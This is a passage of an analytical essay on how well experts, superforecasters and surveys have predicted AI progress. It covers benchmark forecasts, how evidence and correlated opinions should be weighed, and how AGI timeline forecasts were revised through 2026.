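The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because all four tests measure language models, which improved at them for largely the same reasons. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four amount to one test, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. The right ratio is probably in between, so we should trust the experts more on questions like these, but by much less than 65 to 1.

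The experts may have done better on AI partly because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

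Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would still have been wrong for all four AI results. The medians of everyone's forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even they did not clearly beat extending the trend.

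Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This supports the tournament's result, though the studies overlap, since both included the MATH test.

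### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about what would happen in AI during 2025. It recruited them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter, and they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Epoch AI published the results in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

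| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
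| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. A prediction of no change from o3's score would have been 9 points too low, so the forecasters did only slightly better. On most of the other tests, they did far better than a prediction of no change.

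The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median of the forecasts made before o3's announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high, so the errors partly canceled out. Also, the 24% score came from OpenAI's testing, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give somewhat lower scores.

The forecast for RE-Bench may also be less accurate than it looks. The result of 1.13 comes from one AI model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher.

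The error on revenue was the most surprising, because these forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected the rate to only double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

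The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much.

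Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that contained it was 58% for revenue, between 70% and 87% for the other questions, and about 77% overall. That is close to the ideal 80%, but it comes from only seven outcomes, and if revenue had grown a little more slowly, many more of the ranges would have contained the answer.

People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the five tests, on average, than those who expected them by 2030, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Since 90% of participants expected such machines by 2040, most people in the later group still had short timelines by most standards. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how accurately people who expect them in 2070 forecast.

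### Earlier tests

Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall tendency to predict too much or too little. But the forecasters underestimated AI's scores on tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

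These errors may not reveal much about AI progress. Prieto points out that some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers over a few months may depend on conference deadlines. A forecaster who understands AI well could still get both kinds of question wrong.

About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site, so the AI questions were either harder or got less careful attention. Accuracy was about the same for questions less than a year ahead as for those about two years ahead, which is encouraging but doesn't show how accuracy changes over twenty years.

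An older survey shows that a good score can be misleading. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they noted that many of the milestones were predicted to be reached within ten years and would show how reliable individual experts were.

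In June 2023, Scott Alexander graded the researchers' answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Their median forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. AI wrote good history essays in 2023, the year they had expected. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and this time their forecasts were poor. AI reached nine milestones before their median forecast date, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. They expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had thought were four to ten years away.

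Alexander graded the 2022 forecasts in 2023, and every median date was 2024 or later, so none of the forecasts could have turned out too early. The eight big surprises are better evidence of a bias, though a single product met five milestones, so those five were not independent.

Alexander suspects that the researchers were partly giving the length of time that sounded right for each task. Over the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, they will seem accurate when AI manages it six years later and badly wrong when AI manages it the next month. If he is right, their good record from 2016 was largely luck.

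The 2016 survey's record has also worsened since Alexander graded it. Its median forecast for AI proving new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066, and the second survey's was 2037. AI did this in 2026. The even split between early and late forecasts in 2023 did not include this forty-year error because the event had not happened yet.

### Forecasts for 2026

In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists predicted lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The participants in the AI Digest survey had foreseen the 40% score a year ahead.

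Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem.

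Other forecasts for 2026 were closer. In January Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August 13:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
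|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* after 50 hours | Not done |
| Organizing | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
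| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

AI had managed about four tasks, with more than four months left. Her probabilities look reasonable, although she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of much larger changes. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

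*AI 2027* made a different kind of forecast, describing a single course of events in detail. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. By October 2026, Todd put the figure at 70% to 90%.

The 65% average gives each category of prediction equal weight, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 scored predictions, doesn't dominate. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%. The results also depend on which forecast the outcome is compared with. METR's time horizons grew 4% faster than in a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario, but at only 66% of the speed shown on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error.

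The forecasters then stretched the rest of the scenario to fit the slower pace. At 65% of the original speed, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method uses the short-range record to correct only the speed of the long-range forecast. If skill at coding doesn't lead to superintelligence in the way the scenario describes, changing the speed won't give the right date.

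Extending a trend worked well in at least one case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasters with people. The best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

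In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasting company Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and that the statistical adjustment connecting those scores to new questions becomes less reliable every month.

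### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

It is natural to give more weight to the AGI dates of people who have forecast AI well so far. Dylan Matthews argues for this in *The AI people have been right a lot*, using his own mistake as an example. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. He was alarmed by how much they talked about AI and wrote an article criticizing them. He now thinks they were right to expect AI to become extremely important, so he trusts them much more.

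They took powerful AI seriously when few institutions did, and some of them, including Cotra, later made accurate forecasts for 2025. Their early judgment is more relevant to AGI because it was about the distant future and was made before language models existed in their present form. But it was also vague. Matthews describes their shared view as an openness to the idea that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. Someone could have held that view in 2015 and expected AGI in 2030 or in 2070.

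Members of a community read the same arguments, so a forecast that many of them got right is still only one test. They also disagree with one another. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both worried about AI for years when they made their Olympiad bet, so someone who trusted their community still would not have known which of them to believe.

People also remember forecasters who turned out to be right. If 421 people each guessed the results of ten coin tosses, four or five would probably get at least nine right by chance. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts whose predictions did badly. To judge whether early believers in a technology deserve trust, we would have to count groups like this one too.

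Choosing the forecasters in advance avoids this problem. Peter Wildeford, for example, was already known as a top forecaster before he came 14th in the AI Digest survey. Someone picked at random would finish 14th or better only about 3% of the time.

Reviewers can assess the same forecaster's record differently. Matthews writes that most of the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he expected AGI by 2027, turned out right. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from the essay and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The successes don't yet include AGI, the prediction most relevant to this report.

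The 2022 tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions. Participants who did well on the short-range questions did not have consistently different views of the long-range risks from those who did badly, with all correlations close to zero. Following the most accurate participants would therefore not have led to a distinct view of the risks. Whether short-range skill helps at long range is still unknown, because nobody knows yet which long-range views are right. The result also concerns only views of risks, so the most accurate participants may still have had different AGI dates.

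A good record of forecasting AI test scores is least useful when people agree about the scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI cites the dispute between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks tests are a poorer guide to progress toward AGI than Lifland does. If both predict the same score for next year, the actual score won't favor either timeline, so the likelihood ratio between them will be 1.

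This invented example illustrates how much weight a forecasting record might deserve. Gina gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 and Hal gives it 20%, so a listener who trusts them equally starts at 45%. Gina then forecasts test scores much better than Hal. If this makes her four times as credible as Hal about AGI, the listener should move to 60%. But if there is a 50% chance that skill at forecasting test scores has no bearing on AGI dates, the listener should move only to 52.5%.

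Forecasting records would be more informative if the questions tested the bridge premise. Two of Cotra's tasks do this to some extent. She gave AI a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper and the same chance of organizing a wedding. By August it had more or less done the first but was nowhere near the second, which needs months of reliable work with many people. Whether someone expects AI to organize weddings soon should depend on how quickly they expect skill at well-defined problems to carry over to such work. Revenue, adoption and time saved on real projects are similar tests, and Epoch AI recommends collecting more data of this kind.

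The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

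## How forecasters weigh evidence and change their dates

Most forecasters have to choose a date before they can learn, in 2030, whose record deserves trust. They have to combine base rates, measured trends, explicit models and other people's opinions, which often imply very different years.

Forecasters often combine estimates by taking a weighted average. For example, a forecaster who wants to know the chance that AGI will arrive within ten years might average estimates from a base rate like Davidson's, a panel of experts, and a model in which AI speeds up its own development.

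| Source | Its estimate | Weight Iris gives it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 6% | 20% | 1% |
| Expert panel | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Model | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Total | | 100% | 41% |

If she moved half of the model's weight to the panel, her forecast would fall to 29%. How much she trusts the model is a judgment, and it affects the forecast as much as most of the numbers in the model do.

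Averaging works well for estimates that answer the same question from mostly the same facts. When Iris learns something new, she should instead multiply her odds by its likelihood ratio. Two independent results, each twice as likely if AGI is near, would multiply her odds by four and raise her probability from 41% to about 74%.

Eli Lifland combined his evidence in roughly the first way in April 2025. Two versions of his group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. The AI Futures Project explains in its history of these forecasts that he allowed for the model being conceptually flawed or incomplete, and that the other approaches he considered mostly pointed to later dates.

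Opinions need more care, because almost any opinion has some supporters. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some AI company researchers they respected expected automated AI research even sooner than they did. They gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it to take longer. But they said that if nobody at the companies thought AI could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could.

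The two judgments are consistent. Suppose there is a 98% chance that at least a few respected researchers expect automation by 2029 if it will happen by then, and an 80% chance if it won't. Hearing that a few do expect it has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Hearing that none do would have a ratio of 0.1, which is strong evidence against automation by 2029.

### When sources share their evidence

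Ten forecasters who agree are worth ten times as much as one only if they make their mistakes independently. If all of them are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, averaging n forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, ten forecasters provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. The equivalent number stays below two no matter how many forecasters are added.

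In November 2026, a single report moved many forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how people reconsidered their dates after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He names the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano as the two most prominent examples, and Dwarkesh Patel also cites the report. Someone who has already read METR's report should therefore move much less in response to these three forecasts than if each rested on separate evidence, because the forecasters have added their own judgment about what the report implies but no new measurements.

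The same problem can arise within one forecast. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
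| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but most of the methods depend on METR's study of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if METR overestimated the speedup, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

Kokotajlo had found a similar agreement in August, when projections from time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. This made him somewhat more confident. The three projections use different data, but he guessed the important inputs for all of them, including the level at which AI could replace programmers. His general sense of how close AI is to that level could therefore have influenced all three.

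Forecasters also influence one another. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected it sooner. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. Kokotajlo's agreement is stronger evidence than if he had just repeated their view, since he examined the argument and could have rejected it. Lifland's case is harder to judge, because spending time with people can change a person's mind with or without good arguments. Knowing what each person thought before they talked helps avoid counting the same opinion twice.

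Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they think agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence. This agreement does make it less likely that a flaw in any single method explains the shift. But AI researchers, platform users and modelers all saw ChatGPT appear in late 2022, so any overreaction to it could have affected every kind of forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

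### How wording moves the answer

We also need to know that people answered the same question before we compare their dates. In Katja Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was about 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but about 121 years until all occupations were automated. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

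An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation of labor also requires companies to deploy the machines. That might explain a gap of a few decades, which is about how long electricity took to raise productivity in American factories. But 69 years seems too long for companies to adopt machines that already do everything better and more cheaply. Many respondents probably pictured something other than a collection of tasks when they read "occupation". Sarma and colleagues also say that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

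Asking for a date can also produce a different forecast from asking for a level. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the pace would have to slow to more than two years per doubling.

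Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, are more consistent with each other. A reader who saw only the experts' date would think they expected much slower progress than their year-end forecast suggests.

The panel's first survey, in summer 2025, had a more serious problem. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best described what had happened. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that a scenario's probability and the percentage of the panel expected to choose it can be very different.

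Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if it isn't. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share of the panel is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

We can also work backward from an answer of "23%". An expert with the same view of the panel who gave that answer would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, while someone who had misread the question would mean a 23% chance. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

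The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". It defended the original question, arguing that researchers can score a forecast about a future vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. It also said its main findings had other support. These are reasonable points, but nobody can recover what each respondent meant. titotal recommends asking people for their own probability and adding a separate question that researchers can score.

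Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with noticing the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Calling this scenario slow may have suggested to respondents that faster progress was normal.

### Why forecasters moved in 2026

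The institute has one clean measurement of how its panel's views changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

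These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Over the same nine months, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The scale measures AI's importance, not when AGI will arrive. The panel's median dates for AGI can't show whether it now expects AGI sooner, because there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

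We can compare these changes in a simple projection that starts from 1.5 hours and treats every doubling as equally hard.

| Assumptions | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Three working years, doubling every 5.5 months | 66 |
| Three working years, doubling every 4 months | 48 |
| One working year, doubling every 4 months | 42 |

The waits are longer than Kokotajlo's because later doublings come faster in his model. But the faster doubling time has about three times as much effect as the lower requirement, so most of this change comes from the input that METR's data can test.

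The forecasters may have counted some of the evidence twice, though. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the new results that supported the faster trend, and Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement because the model impressed him. Using the model in both ways is justified only if he learned something from using it that its measured time horizon didn't show. METR had also switched to a new set of tasks. Costa's comparison suggests that the switch alone would shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to about 4.6, which is nearly all of Lifland's change. The new tasks may well be a better measure, but in that case Lifland was correcting an old estimate rather than responding to faster progress.

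Patel changed his mind in November more because of an argument than because of a trend. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Then AI solved famous problems in mathematics, and Patel argues that AI research will be next. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence AI can ask profound new questions, but AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. Patel therefore thinks persistent trial and error, guided by ideas from many fields, will be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

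He also cites signs that this has begun. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 worth of AI coding help a day to over $7,000. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and usage can rise sevenfold without research speeding up nearly that much. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is closer to the evidence Patel needs.

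Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work in AI is turning vague goals into something researchers can measure. He answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He and a student, Jerry Han, also studied public training data from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did, and that most of the gain came from filtering text and generating artificial examples. AI researchers can do both without being experts in other fields.

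This is a good answer for the kind of training they studied. It is less convincing for work such as running a laboratory or managing people, where the useful data may not exist yet. Patel says that present AI is worse than people at almost everything and can't edit his videos. His date depends on improved AI researchers fixing those weaknesses quickly.

### The same facts with different dates

Ege Erdil knows about the mathematics results too. In his debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he predicted that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

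Erdil doubts that automating AI research will lead quickly to everything else. For that to happen, the feedback loop that he and Kokotajlo disagree about would have to continue for many orders of magnitude before running out. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, ten years of progress will happen in about six months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear relatively quickly after that.

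Invented numbers show how two such people could agree about AI research and still disagree about the outcome.

| | AI research is automated in time | If so, AI then surpasses every expert before 2029 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone like Kokotajlo | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Someone like Erdil | 80% | 25% | 20% |

More evidence that AI can do research would change both forecasts by raising the 80%, but it would not bring them together. Evidence about the middle column could, and a good test would be whether research speeds up as AI improves while computing power stays the same. METR's report doesn't quite provide this test. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that more computing power for experiments was probably also a cause. If he is right, the report is weaker evidence for a loop that has to run on a fixed supply of computers.

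Some disagreements about dates involve different predictions for the next year as well as different views of what test scores would mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores for 2025.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to locate such disagreements in a 2025 pilot survey. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI had reached certain milestones.

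| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Success at month-long projects would bring the superforecasters' forecasts close to the experts'. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027. The strongest condition was a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. If that happened, the experts in the survey thought a tripling would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

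METR concluded that the month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, but they would do so only if AI succeeds at them. If both groups gave success a 30% chance, then by the averaging rule, failure would leave the experts at about 20% and lower the superforecasters to about 4%, widening the gap from 12 points to 16. These figures are rough because medians don't have to follow the rule exactly.

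The groups were even further apart on what acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. Most experts took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and doubted that AGI would overcome physical limits so fast. With 18 participants, none of these figures is precise, and METR warns that the experts don't represent the whole field.

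### Does a run of revisions prove a mistake?

When forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, it can seem that they should have moved further the first time. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* emphasizes the forecasts on Metaculus, where the median date for general AI moved 16 years earlier in two yearly steps between 2021 and 2023.

By the averaging rule, a forecaster who can foresee the next revision should make it now, but knowing only its likely direction doesn't justify a change. Suppose a forecast is at 30%, and there is a 90% chance that the next major AI model will be disappointing and lower it to 28%, and a 10% chance that the model will be astonishing and raise it to 48%. The next revision will probably be downward, but the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 30%, so the forecast should stay where it is until the model is released.

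The rule also doesn't apply to medians, which people usually report as their dates. Jack gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and he will find out next year which it is. His median is 2030 now. Next year it will either stay there or jump to 2060, so on average it will move 12 years later, even though his probabilities are consistent.

The Metaculus record is weak evidence of a mistake. Two revisions in a row will go the same way half the time by chance. The first revision, of 12 years, was suspiciously large, but that doesn't show that the next forecast would also be too late. In October 2025 the median for what appears to be the same question was still 2033. Anyone who in 2023 had expected the drift to continue, and so chosen a date several years before 2033, would have had to move it later to agree with Metaculus.

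The AI Futures Project has published a longer record of its forecasters' median dates for AGI. The 2018 and early 2020 figures are rough because Kokotajlo gave only his probability for 2040 at the time. The last row applies the change of about 1.5 years that the group announced in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
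| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, counting the move to 2035 in mid-2024. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in the same direction would be 1 in 16. If he consistently reacted too little to new evidence, and each revision therefore had an 80% chance of going in the same direction as the last, the chance would be 41%. The run is therefore evidence that Lifland was reacting too slowly, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 7.

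That calculation probably exaggerates the case against him. He could have recorded the change from 2038 to 2031 as one revision instead of three, which would have made the run shorter. Someone who expected the run to continue in April 2025 would have been wrong, since his next two revisions moved his date later. Kokotajlo's dates also moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. By November 2026, the whole group had moved their dates earlier again.

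### Two responses to surprise

People who have repeatedly underestimated AI can respond by moving their dates earlier or by trusting their detailed models less and base rates more. In 2022 Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after he and most other forecasters badly underestimated AI's scores on the MATH and MMLU tests. Moving dates earlier makes sense when the errors share a cause that is still present, as when Ajeya Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms were improving.

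Relying more on base rates can move a forecast later even when AI has improved faster than expected. Davidson's calculation gives AGI only a small chance in the next decade, so a forecaster whose model predicts 2028 will move to a later date if they lose faith in the model and turn to the base rate. That would be a strange reaction to faster progress. A surprise can show that a model is wrong without making the base rate, which ignores the new results, a better guide.

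Lifland and colleagues faced this problem in November, when they estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They responded partly by keeping only the runs of their model that matched the new figure, which produced the very early date of February 2027. They also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

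A forecaster can make both responses at once. Suppose someone puts 80% weight on a model like theirs and 20% on a rival view in which computing power explains more of the recent acceleration. A report like METR's had a 4% chance under the model and a 20% chance under the rival view. After the report, the weight on the model should fall to about 44%.

| | Weight before | Chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, before | Weight after | The same chance, after |
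|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 25% | 44% | 90% |
| Rival view | 20% | 20% | 56% | 30% |
| Combined | | 24% | | 57% |

The report more than doubles this forecaster's probability but leaves it well below the model's 90%, because the model has just failed a test. The numbers are invented, and a different rival view would change the result. Still, Lifland and colleagues have recently made errors in both directions. AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than *AI 2027* had predicted, then sped up more in 2026 than their models had allowed for. These errors give them more reason to widen their range than to keep moving it in one direction.
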